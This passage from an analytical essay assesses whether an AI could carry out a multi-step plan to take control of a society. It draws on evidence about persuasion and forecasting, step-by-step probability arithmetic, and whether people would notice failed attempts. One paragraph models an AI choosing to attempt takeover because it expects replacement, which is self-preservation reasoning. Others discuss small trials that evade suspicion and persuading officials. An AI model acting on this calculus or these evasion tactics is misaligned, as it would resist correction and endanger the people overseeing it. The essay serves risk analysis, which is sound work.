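Barak and Edelman say they are sceptical about social manipulation. They compare it to getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child, where being much more intelligent soon stops helping. Later evidence counts against this as a general rule. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Skilled people had evidently not reached the limit of persuasion in those settings.

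Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own interests. They object to an earlier test, in which AI models tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the newer result on donations. Persuading someone to betray an employer or ignore a safety rule is a different task, and the donation result doesn't show how much better than people an AI would be at it.

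How much a persuasive AI gains also depends on who has to agree. Suppose a human persuades 5% of the people they approach and an AI persuades 15%. If a plan needs the help of one particular official, the AI will still fail 85% of the time. If any one of twenty officials would do and the AI asks them all, it has a 96% chance of persuading at least one, compared with 64% for the human. But on average 17 of the 20 would refuse the AI, and any of them could report the request.

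### Evidence on forecasting

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Some specialised systems seem to have caught up sooner. An AI built by the company Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus users gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. AI systems then took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

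Tournaments with so few questions involve a lot of luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches. The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence. In July it found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

These results don't yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully *better* than trained people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers their prediction a good test because AI could either level off near the human level or keep improving. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he puts the odds at about 70 to 30 in favour of further improvement. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who found with colleagues in a 2010 study that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only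 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that little room for improvement remains. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their results uncertain, so even a large gain in skill may produce only small gains there.

Barak and Edelman's main issue is how far ahead anyone can predict events. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. On those questions, greater skill extended the useful range fivefold, more than the example of an error that doubles every two days would suggest. But both ranges are under a year, and a plan to take control of a society might take much longer.

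Hardly any evidence exists yet about AI forecasts over longer periods. Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of common colds in the US would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7% and the other at 8.8%, while a leading human forecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement shows that the systems reason much as a good human forecaster does, but nobody will know for years whether any of these forecasts is right.

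A planner also has to forecast what people would do if it took a certain action, whereas most tournament questions are about what will happen anyway. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them. Experts told Alexander that they thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions, though they expected gradual improvement.

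Some forecasting companies already use a form of rehearsal. They give an AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, compare it with what happened, and adjust the system. They can repeat this as often as they like, whereas a human forecaster would remember the outcome. This supports King's side of the argument, since the system improves by practising on human records. But a forecast can't change past events, so the method can't show how people would respond to the planner.

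Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, do react. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, but his forecasting advantage shrank as he used it. He told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the gain, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

### Eight steps in a row

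Suppose a plan has eight steps and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is then the chances of success at each step multiplied together.

| Assumption | Chance that all eight steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds 98% of the time | 85% |
| Each step succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| 90%, with an even chance of one retry after a failure | 64% |
| The same, but after the first failure every attempt succeeds only 70% of the time | 52% |

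If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and half of failures allow a second attempt with the same chance, retries raise the step's overall chance of success to 94.5%. The chance that all eight steps succeed is then 64%.

Lee and King could both accept these figures and still disagree about which row applies. If a simulator makes each step look 98% reliable when the true figure is 90%, the planner expects to succeed 85% of the time but succeeds only 43% of the time. An error of eight percentage points per step might be hard to detect in a few trials.

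The first three rows also assume that the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. This is probably false, and the estimates could be too high or too low as a result. Suppose the planner's picture of human behaviour is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each step succeeds 98% of the time if it is good and 82% if it is bad. The average is still 90%, but the whole plan now succeeds 53% of the time instead of 43%, because steps that share a cause tend to succeed together.

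Failures can also make later steps harder. In the last row of the table, the first failure puts people on their guard, which reduces the value of the retry from 21 percentage points to 9. If the first attempt failed because the planner had misunderstood something, a second attempt based on the same misunderstanding may be useless.

The number of steps depends partly on how the plan is described. Anyone can split a 90% step into two steps of about 95% each without changing the plan's chances. But someone who splits all eight steps and mistakenly keeps 90% for each of the sixteen will calculate a 19% chance of success. A long list of steps is therefore a poor argument against a plan unless there is separate evidence about each one. A planner can also look for shorter plans, and a plan with four 90% steps succeeds 66% of the time.

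Having several plans also helps. If three independent plans each have a 43% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 82%. This assumes that one plan's failure doesn't spoil the others and that they don't all depend on the same mistake, as plans rehearsed in a single simulator probably would.

An AI with a poor plan might still attempt it, and fail, if it expects little from waiting. Suppose it values success at 100, being shut down after a failed attempt at 0, and waiting under human control at 50. It should act only if it expects to succeed more than half the time, so a chance of 43% isn't enough. But if it expects its developers to replace it soon and values waiting at only 10, it should act even at 11%.

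### What people would learn from a failure

Whether a plan would fail and whether people would notice the attempt and learn from it are separate questions. An AI could abandon a plan halfway without anyone realising it had one. People could also see exactly what was happening and be too slow to prevent it. Even a failed attempt could do enormous harm.

Learning from failed attempts matters most when there are many attempts. Suppose different AI systems make ten attempts over several years, and the first has a 5% chance of success. If people learn nothing from the failures and the chance stays at 5%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 40%. If every failure leads to repairs that halve the next attempt's chance, the total is about 10%. The first plan has the same chance of success in both cases, so evidence that a particular plan would probably fail is only part of a case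 for safety.

One reply to Lee's first essay suggested that failures would often be visible, because a company would probably notice if a stranger asked its employees oddly specific questions, and would warn everyone. Another commenter objected that large organisations regularly fall for fraudulent emails. The incidents of 2026 support both views. People eventually discovered AI agents attacking real systems, but some of the agents had been active for days, and one breach may have gone unreported for months.

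Small trials would be harder to recognise than a full attempt. A planner could learn something about how people respond to a certain kind of message from ordinary advertising or customer service, where nothing would look wrong. But if it needed 20 trials and each had a 5% chance of making someone suspicious, the chance of raising suspicion at least once would be 64%. A planner that relies on trials to correct its simulator therefore gives people some of the warning that rehearsal was meant to avoid.

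Suspicion is useful only if someone investigates and finds the right cause. A company might blame a strange series of requests on an ordinary criminal, or fix one fault and leave similar ones in place. KataGo's developer defended against the attack he knew about, and attackers then found new versions of it. An organisation may also have good reasons not to publish what went wrong, such as lawsuits or the risk of helping other attackers, and then others can't learn from the failure.

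Barak and Edelman recommend using AI tools to make important computer systems much harder to break into, including by proving mathematically that the software does what it should. This defence doesn't depend on seeing a failure first. It would also help against human attackers, so it would be worthwhile even if no AI ever rehearsed a plan against people. But such a proof doesn't cover the people who use the software, who could still be persuaded to let an attacker in.
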